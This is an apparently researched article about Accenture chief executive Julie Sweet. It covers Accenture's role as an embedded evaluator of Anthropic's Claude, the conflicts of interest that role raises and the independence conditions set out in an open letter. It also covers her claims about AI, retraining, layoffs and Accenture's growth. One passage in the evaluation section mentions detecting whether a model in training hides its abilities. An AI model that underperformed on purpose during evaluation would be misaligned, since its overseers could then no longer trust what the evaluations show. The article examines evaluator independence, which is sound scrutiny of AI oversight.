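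It is unclear how much money is at stake. In March 2026 Accenture told investors that it expected its work with a group of newer AI and data partners to more than double. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir among those partners. On the October earnings call, less than two weeks after the evaluation agreement, Sweet listed "the ecosystem", her term for Accenture's technology partners, as one of the quarter's big growth drivers. Neither statement gave a separate figure for Anthropic. Without one, an outsider can't compare what Accenture earns from evaluating Claude with what it earns from selling it.

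### Can Accenture be independent?

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of research groups that evaluate AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter does not mention Accenture, but several of its conditions are directly relevant to the company's appointment.

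| Condition in the letter | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The AI company does not own or govern the evaluator | Accenture is a separate public company |
| The two have no other significant commercial business | Accenture sells Claude-based work and is the largest user of Claude Code |
| The evaluator can count on funding even after unflattering findings | Anthropic pays for the work directly |
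| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees | Access is "comparable to an employee's", with no level specified |
| Evaluators can publish, subject to narrow and temporary redactions | No standard for reporting exists yet |
| The company embeds several evaluators with different expertise | Accenture is the first |

Accenture clearly fails the second condition. Whether it meets the others depends on details the companies may still work out, such as whether "an employee" means a new engineer or the head of a safety team.

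The second condition has a precedent in financial auditing that is connected to Accenture's own history. Accenture began as the consulting business of the Andersen group and separated from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2000. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services, which brought in slightly more than the audit did in 2000. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Accenture had no part in Enron's audits, but the reason for the rule applies to it now, since an evaluator with a second, larger business to protect has a motive to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

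The two cases differ in one respect that helps Accenture. Most of its money from Claude comes through clients who want AI that works, and they would blame Accenture if it sold them a model with dangers its staff had missed. It also works with OpenAI, so it could move some clients to another model if Claude proved unsafe. These are reasons to be honest, but they are strongest for flaws that clients would notice and weaker for dangers to other people, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the bank's chatbot might still work perfectly.

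Anthropic said it chose a firm with this kind of business because it wants Accenture's practical knowledge of how businesses use AI to inform the evaluations. That knowledge is useful for testing whether safeguards will work in a bank or a hospital, but less useful for detecting whether a model in training is hiding its abilities. It is also hard to separate from the conflict of interest, because Accenture learned how businesses use Claude largely by selling them work based on it.

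Anthropic largely agreed with the critics about payment. Stanciuc reported that it said a pooled fund or government should pay for evaluations, and that it was paying Accenture itself because neither source existed yet. This is a fair defence of starting now, since waiting for an ideal fund could leave new models with no embedded evaluators. But it doesn't answer the objection about Accenture's other business, because Accenture would still make money when Claude sells well, even if a government paid every evaluator's salary. The companies could reduce that problem by publishing Accenture's revenue from Claude and by ensuring that nobody who sells Claude decides the evaluators' pay or promotion.

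### Other possible evaluators

A nonprofit evaluator avoids the conflict of interest that comes from selling Claude, but it may have others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that many of the forum's 12 member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who signed the open letter as chief executive of Guidelight and once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

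The forum's letter recommended its detailed independence standard, AEF-1, as a model. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagined an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is examining. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh. That worry applies to Accenture as well as to nonprofits, because any evaluator that needs the developer's permission for access could lose it by offending the developer.

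Bak-Coleman called such evaluations "clearly captured", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. Shared donors and former jobs give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but to show that they acted on it, he would need an example of a finding they softened or left out.

The open letter allows temporary redactions for intellectual property and public safety, so even an honest evaluator may have to ask readers to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. If Anthropic redacted part of a report by Accenture's evaluators, readers would have more reason to doubt the rest because of what Accenture sells.

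Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for money, and a law could give them access without its permission. It could also make developers liable for harm that their models cause to third parties. That would legally enforce the responsibility Sweet assigns to developers, and an injured person could sue the developer over a flaw that no deployer could have found. However, the government would have to recruit people with Faculty's skills and protect them from political pressure over what they report.

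## What she says AI does to jobs and to clients

Sweet expects AI to create many jobs. At Davos in January 2024 she said that current workers would not get those jobs unless governments and companies worked together to retrain them. By September 2025 Accenture had taught more than 550,000 employees the basics of generative AI, and it was also letting go of people it judged it could not retrain. She tells investors that AI will bring Accenture more work than it takes away.

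### Retraining as the condition

Sweet argues that AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, which saves money, and that the employer or its client spends the savings on projects it could not afford before. Those projects need people with different skills. A clerk at a hypothetical bank who used to answer customers' letters, for example, would need training to maintain the chatbot that now answers them. Without that training, the new job would go to someone from outside the bank.

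This is more careful than a plain forecast that AI creates jobs, because it allows that total employment could rise while many workers lose out. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Sweet told the 2024 panel that Accenture spends $1 billion a year on training, or about $1,350 for each of the 740,000 people it then employed. She also said the one question Accenture asks every candidate, whether for a job in coding, strategy or personnel, is what they have learned in the last six months. Baking a cake is an acceptable answer, because the company wants people who like to learn.

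The question is a sensible way to choose recruits, but it limits what a government can learn from Accenture's experience. A government can't select people who enjoy learning, as a company that hires 100,000 people a year can, and has to retrain whoever lives in the country.

Accenture's staff averaged 13 hours of training each in one quarter in the spring of 2023, according to the trade publication CRN. That is about an hour a week, which is enough to learn a new tool but probably not a new occupation, although some people received much more.

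### What "human in the lead" means

In January 2026 Sweet told Mike Allen of Axios at Davos that "the future of AI and companies is human in the lead", according to Business Chief's *Why Accenture CEO Julie Sweet Says AI Must be Human-Centric*. She wanted to drop the usual phrase, "human in the loop", which means that a person checks or approves an AI system's output. She objected that this role does not inspire people. She did not explain "human in the lead" much further, but a speaker at a webinar covered by MarketBeat credited the phrase to her and explained that humans stay responsible and set the direction and boundaries.

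At the bank, a human in the loop would read each fee waiver the chatbot proposes and approve or reject it. A human in the lead would decide which waivers the chatbot may grant on its own and when it must pass a customer to a person, and would be accountable for the results. The second job is more interesting, and Sweet may also be right that people do the first badly, since someone who approves hundreds of similar waivers a day will soon stop reading them.

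The phrase "humans in the lead" describes who has authority over AI, not how many people still have jobs. One manager can lead a chatbot that does the work of 50 clerks. Sweet gave an example on an earnings call in June 2026, when she described Accenture's work for the retailer Bath & Body Works as having AI agents throughout and "humans in the lead". The result, she said, was "automation replacing manual effort".

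Some checking is also worth keeping even if nobody enjoys it. The loan officer who reviews the bank's borderline refusals is a human in the loop, and applicants would be worse off without her. Sweet presumably does not want to abolish such checks, since her five-question test includes a question about how a company monitors its AI, but a manager could easily take the slogan as permission to drop them.

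She also told Allen that many companies have too many managers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as duplicated work. This is a useful warning against blaming AI for every layoff. Such overstaffing also makes AI's effect on jobs harder to measure, because a company can cut managers it never needed in the same month that it introduces AI agents.

### The people Accenture let go

Accenture announced 19,000 job cuts in March 2023, according to Fortune. Three months later, Sweet told investors that the company had already automated 13,000 jobs in its operations business that year, without generative AI, and had retrained and redeployed the people who held them. Both statements can be true, since the cuts may have affected other staff, but the company was planning to cut more jobs than the 13,000 whose holders it said it had retrained.

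She was more direct in September 2025. In Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), she called retraining the company's "primary strategy" and said Accenture was "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom reskilling "is not a viable path for the skills we need". The exits were part of a six-month programme that also included selling two businesses Accenture had bought. Accenture forecast charges of about $865 million for the programme, but by April 2026 it had disclosed $923 million in restructuring charges, according to *Accenture's Julie Sweet blew up 50 years of company history* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company expected to save more than $1 billion and reinvest it.

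Accenture's headcount fell from about 791,000 to 779,000 in a single quarter, and The Free Press Journal's *Accenture Announces Over 11,000 Job Cuts Amid AI-Driven Restructuring* treated the drop as the number of layoffs. But headcount also changes when people resign, retire or join, so Accenture may have dismissed considerably more or fewer than 12,000 people.

Sweet did not explain on that call how Accenture decides that retraining is not viable. She said the judgement was based on the company's experience, but "viable" could mean that a person cannot learn the work or that hiring somebody else is cheaper. If it means the second, a company could retrain many employees and still dismiss many others who could have learned the work. Her Davos argument would apply especially to them, because they need training and no longer have an employer to provide it.

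In a magazine interview, Sweet predicted a "talent rotation" at companies that adopt AI, because "not everyone is going to make the journey". She repeated the point to Lichtenberg and said that leaders had a duty to bring along as many people as they could. Her frankness makes her optimistic claim more credible, but it also narrows it. She is in effect saying that AI will create enough work for people who can adapt, and nobody knows how many people can.

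### Promotion for people who use AI

In 2026 Accenture made AI skills a condition of promotion. According to Business Chief's *Why Julie Sweet Sees 'a Future of More' With AI Growth*, the Financial Times saw an internal email telling senior managers that the company was tracking their weekly logins to its AI tools and would consider only regular users for leadership roles.

Sweet told Lichtenberg that Accenture took the same approach when it moved to digital work in the 2010s, changing its promotion criteria only after giving employees tools, training and clear notice for a couple of years. This time it put an AI course online in late 2025, and more than 500,000 people had completed it by April 2026. This approach is fair to employees, who had notice of the requirement and a way to meet it.

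The measure in the email, a count of logins, is weaker than the policy. An ambitious manager can open a tool every morning without learning anything, and a manager who sensibly keeps a client's confidential records out of an AI system would record fewer logins. Sweet told Lichtenberg that people lose trust when their incentives don't match the company's stated goals. Counting logins creates that risk for a company whose stated goal is to use AI responsibly.

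### Whether Accenture's growth proves her point

Sweet can point to some evidence from Accenture's history. She said in 2023 that the company has to find at least 10% more productivity every year in its managed services contracts, under which it runs part of a client's operations. At 10% a year, a contract that needed 100 people would need about 62 after five years if the amount of work stayed the same. But Accenture's total workforce kept growing, because clients bought more.

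| Date | Approximate headcount |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 |
| January 2024 | 740,000 |
| May 2025 | 791,000 |
| August 2025 | 779,000 |
| June 2026 | 798,000 |

These figures show that a company can automate heavily and hire heavily at the same time, so automation doesn't have to shrink a company's workforce. They don't establish that AI creates jobs across an economy.

Accenture adds jobs partly by buying other companies, 23 of them in the year to August 2025. That summer it also agreed to buy CyberCX, a security company, which was expected to bring in about 1,400 specialists. They would count towards Accenture's growth although their jobs already existed. Outsourcing has a similar effect. If a bank hands its payroll department to Accenture, the payroll jobs may move to Accenture while the bank's own workforce shrinks. Accenture also told investors that it was taking market share, so some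 of its new jobs may have replaced jobs at competitors.

Most of the growth since 2019 came before companies used generative AI at scale. The workforce grew by 48% between 2019 and January 2024, but by only 8% in the next two and a half years. AI is one plausible cause of the slowdown, but clients were also cautious about spending and the US government cut back its contracts. Even so, the more recent period is a better guide to the effects of newer AI than the whole series, and it is much less encouraging.

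Sweet kept one promise about jobs. When Accenture announced the exits in September 2025, it said it would increase its headcount in the following year, and by June 2026 it had added about 19,000 people. This growth doesn't help the people Accenture let go unless it rehired them.

### "A future of more"

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sweet contrasted headlines predicting fewer jobs and "less human relevance" with what she called "a future of more". Business Chief compared her view with that of Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, who had told the Financial Times that he expected AI to automate white-collar roles within 18 months.

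Suleyman's deadline falls around August 2027, when Accenture's current financial year ends. Accenture plans to add workers in all its markets during that year. If Suleyman is right about jobs as well as technology, a company with nearly 800,000 mostly white-collar employees should be among the first to shrink.

The two forecasts may differ mainly about how fast companies can use AI. Sweet told investors in September 2025 that large companies were adopting AI slowly because their data, processes and skills were not ready. A model could therefore be able to do most of a clerk's work long before the clerk's employer is ready to use it. Suleyman could then be right about what AI can do but wrong about when people will lose their jobs. The delay would give governments time to retrain workers but would not reduce the eventual losses.

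Sweet expects more work because of what happened with earlier technologies. She said in New Delhi that companies and countries had prospered by embracing new technologies in the last decade, and that advanced AI "should be the same". But earlier software mostly took over narrow, repetitive tasks, so people could retrain for work it couldn't do. If AI can learn the new tasks too, a worker may finish a two-year course just as the job it led to disappears. Arvind Krishna of IBM told the 2024 Davos panel that the half-life of skills had fallen from 30 years to seven. Retraining still makes sense at that rate, but it would make much less sense if the half-life fell to two years.

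Both forecasters have a commercial interest in being believed. Microsoft gains if businesses believe AI can replace expensive labour, and Accenture gains if they believe AI needs a great deal of expert help. The two companies jointly own a consultancy, Avanade. Employment records from many companies, including what happened to the people who lost jobs, would be much better evidence than either executive's prediction.

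Sweet's forecast is also in tension with her account of her clients. At Davos in 2026 she called productivity "a nice way of saying saving money" and said that 78% of leaders in an Accenture study saw growth as AI's greatest promise. But four months earlier she had told investors that almost every chief executive she spoke to had turned "way too far toward productivity". By her account, clients hoped for growth but had so far mostly used AI to cut costs, the use most likely to eliminate jobs.

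### What she told investors

Sweet presented responsible AI to investors as a selling point from the beginning. On the June 2023 earnings call, a week after Accenture announced its $3 billion AI investment, she said the company was "leading with responsible AI to be the most trusted source" of help with the risks. She was also fairly cautious about the technology, saying that generative AI was good at documentation but not ready for large companies' complicated systems, and that nobody yet knew what it would cost.

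By September 2025 her main complaint was that companies were talking about AI more than acting on it. She told analysts that AI had captured boards' attention faster than any technology in two decades, but that its value had been "underwhelming for many" and most large companies were slow to adopt it at scale. She added that this was why clients were turning to Accenture. Her diagnosis is plausible, but here again Accenture sells the solution.

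Investors feared that clients would soon need consultancies less. Consultancies traditionally charge for people's time, so if AI lets 70 people do the work of 100, clients will ask to pay for 70. Some may do the work themselves. On the same call, a JPMorgan analyst asked Sweet whether AI would be "deflationary", meaning that consultancies would earn less for the same work. She said AI was "expansionary", because clients spend what they save on the next items on a "virtually unlimited" list.

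Clients have limited money to spend, even if the list is unlimited. In June 2026 an analyst from Goldman Sachs asked whether the cost of AI itself was squeezing clients' budgets. According to Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), Sweet said the effect on services was not material so far, but acknowledged that clients' budgets "haven't been increasing", even with AI. If the bank saves $3 million on an Accenture contract, Accenture makes up the lost revenue only if the bank spends all of the savings on more Accenture work. The bank could instead spend the money on AI models, give it to shareholders or hire a rival.

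Sweet responded to this risk by looking for other customers and other ways to charge. On the June call she announced a business for medium-sized companies and the purchase of three security companies that charge for products rather than hours. The plan is sensible and suggests that she took the threat to hourly work seriously. But the shares fell by a record 20% that day on fears that AI was disrupting consulting, according to Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*. Investors had other reasons for concern, including a 3% fall in new bookings at constant exchange rates and a conflict in the Middle East that had cost the company about $100 million in revenue.

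Accenture's next results, reported on 1 October 2026, were better. Quarterly revenue had risen by 7% at constant exchange rates, and Fairfield reported Sweet as saying that the company continued to "view AI as a tailwind". The shares rose by more than 17%. They had earlier fallen nearly 60% from their peak, according to Sirois (2026) in *Accenture Lost 15% Over a Year*.

At Accenture's investor day on 14 October, Sweet conceded that AI efficiencies could affect the company's business "more than ever before", according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). She still believed new demand would far exceed the demand AI replaced. The company's growth at constant exchange rates only partly supports that view.

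| Financial year, ending in August | Revenue growth |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 7% |
| 2026 | About 5% |
| 2027, forecast | 3% to 6% |
| 2028, target | At least mid-single-digit |
| From 2029, target | Mid- to high-single-digit |

AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings* gives the figure for 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026) gives the forecast for 2027. Growth had slowed while Accenture's AI work expanded quickly, and the company does not promise a clear acceleration until 2029. It had also expected acquisitions to supply about 1.5 percentage points of growth in 2026. These results don't refute Sweet, because growth might have been even slower without AI, but they are about as consistent with AI adding and removing similar amounts of work as with AI helping growth.

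They also make the most pessimistic forecasts look premature. A consultancy that AI was quickly making obsolete would probably not have sold more in every region and industry group. Morgan Stanley's analysts took a position in between, keeping a neutral rating after the investor day and a price target of $195, below the roughly $214 at which the shares had traded on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线 (2026). They wanted evidence that Accenture could repeat its AI returns from one client to the next.

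Even if Sweet is right about Accenture's business, its employees may not benefit much. She said on the October call that AI had raised revenue per employee and that the company would hire more slowly in 2027, though it would still hire entry-level staff. If revenue grows 5% a year and revenue per employee grows 4%, the workforce grows only about 1%. Accenture could then meet its targets and reward its shareholders while creating very few of the new jobs that Sweet described at Davos.
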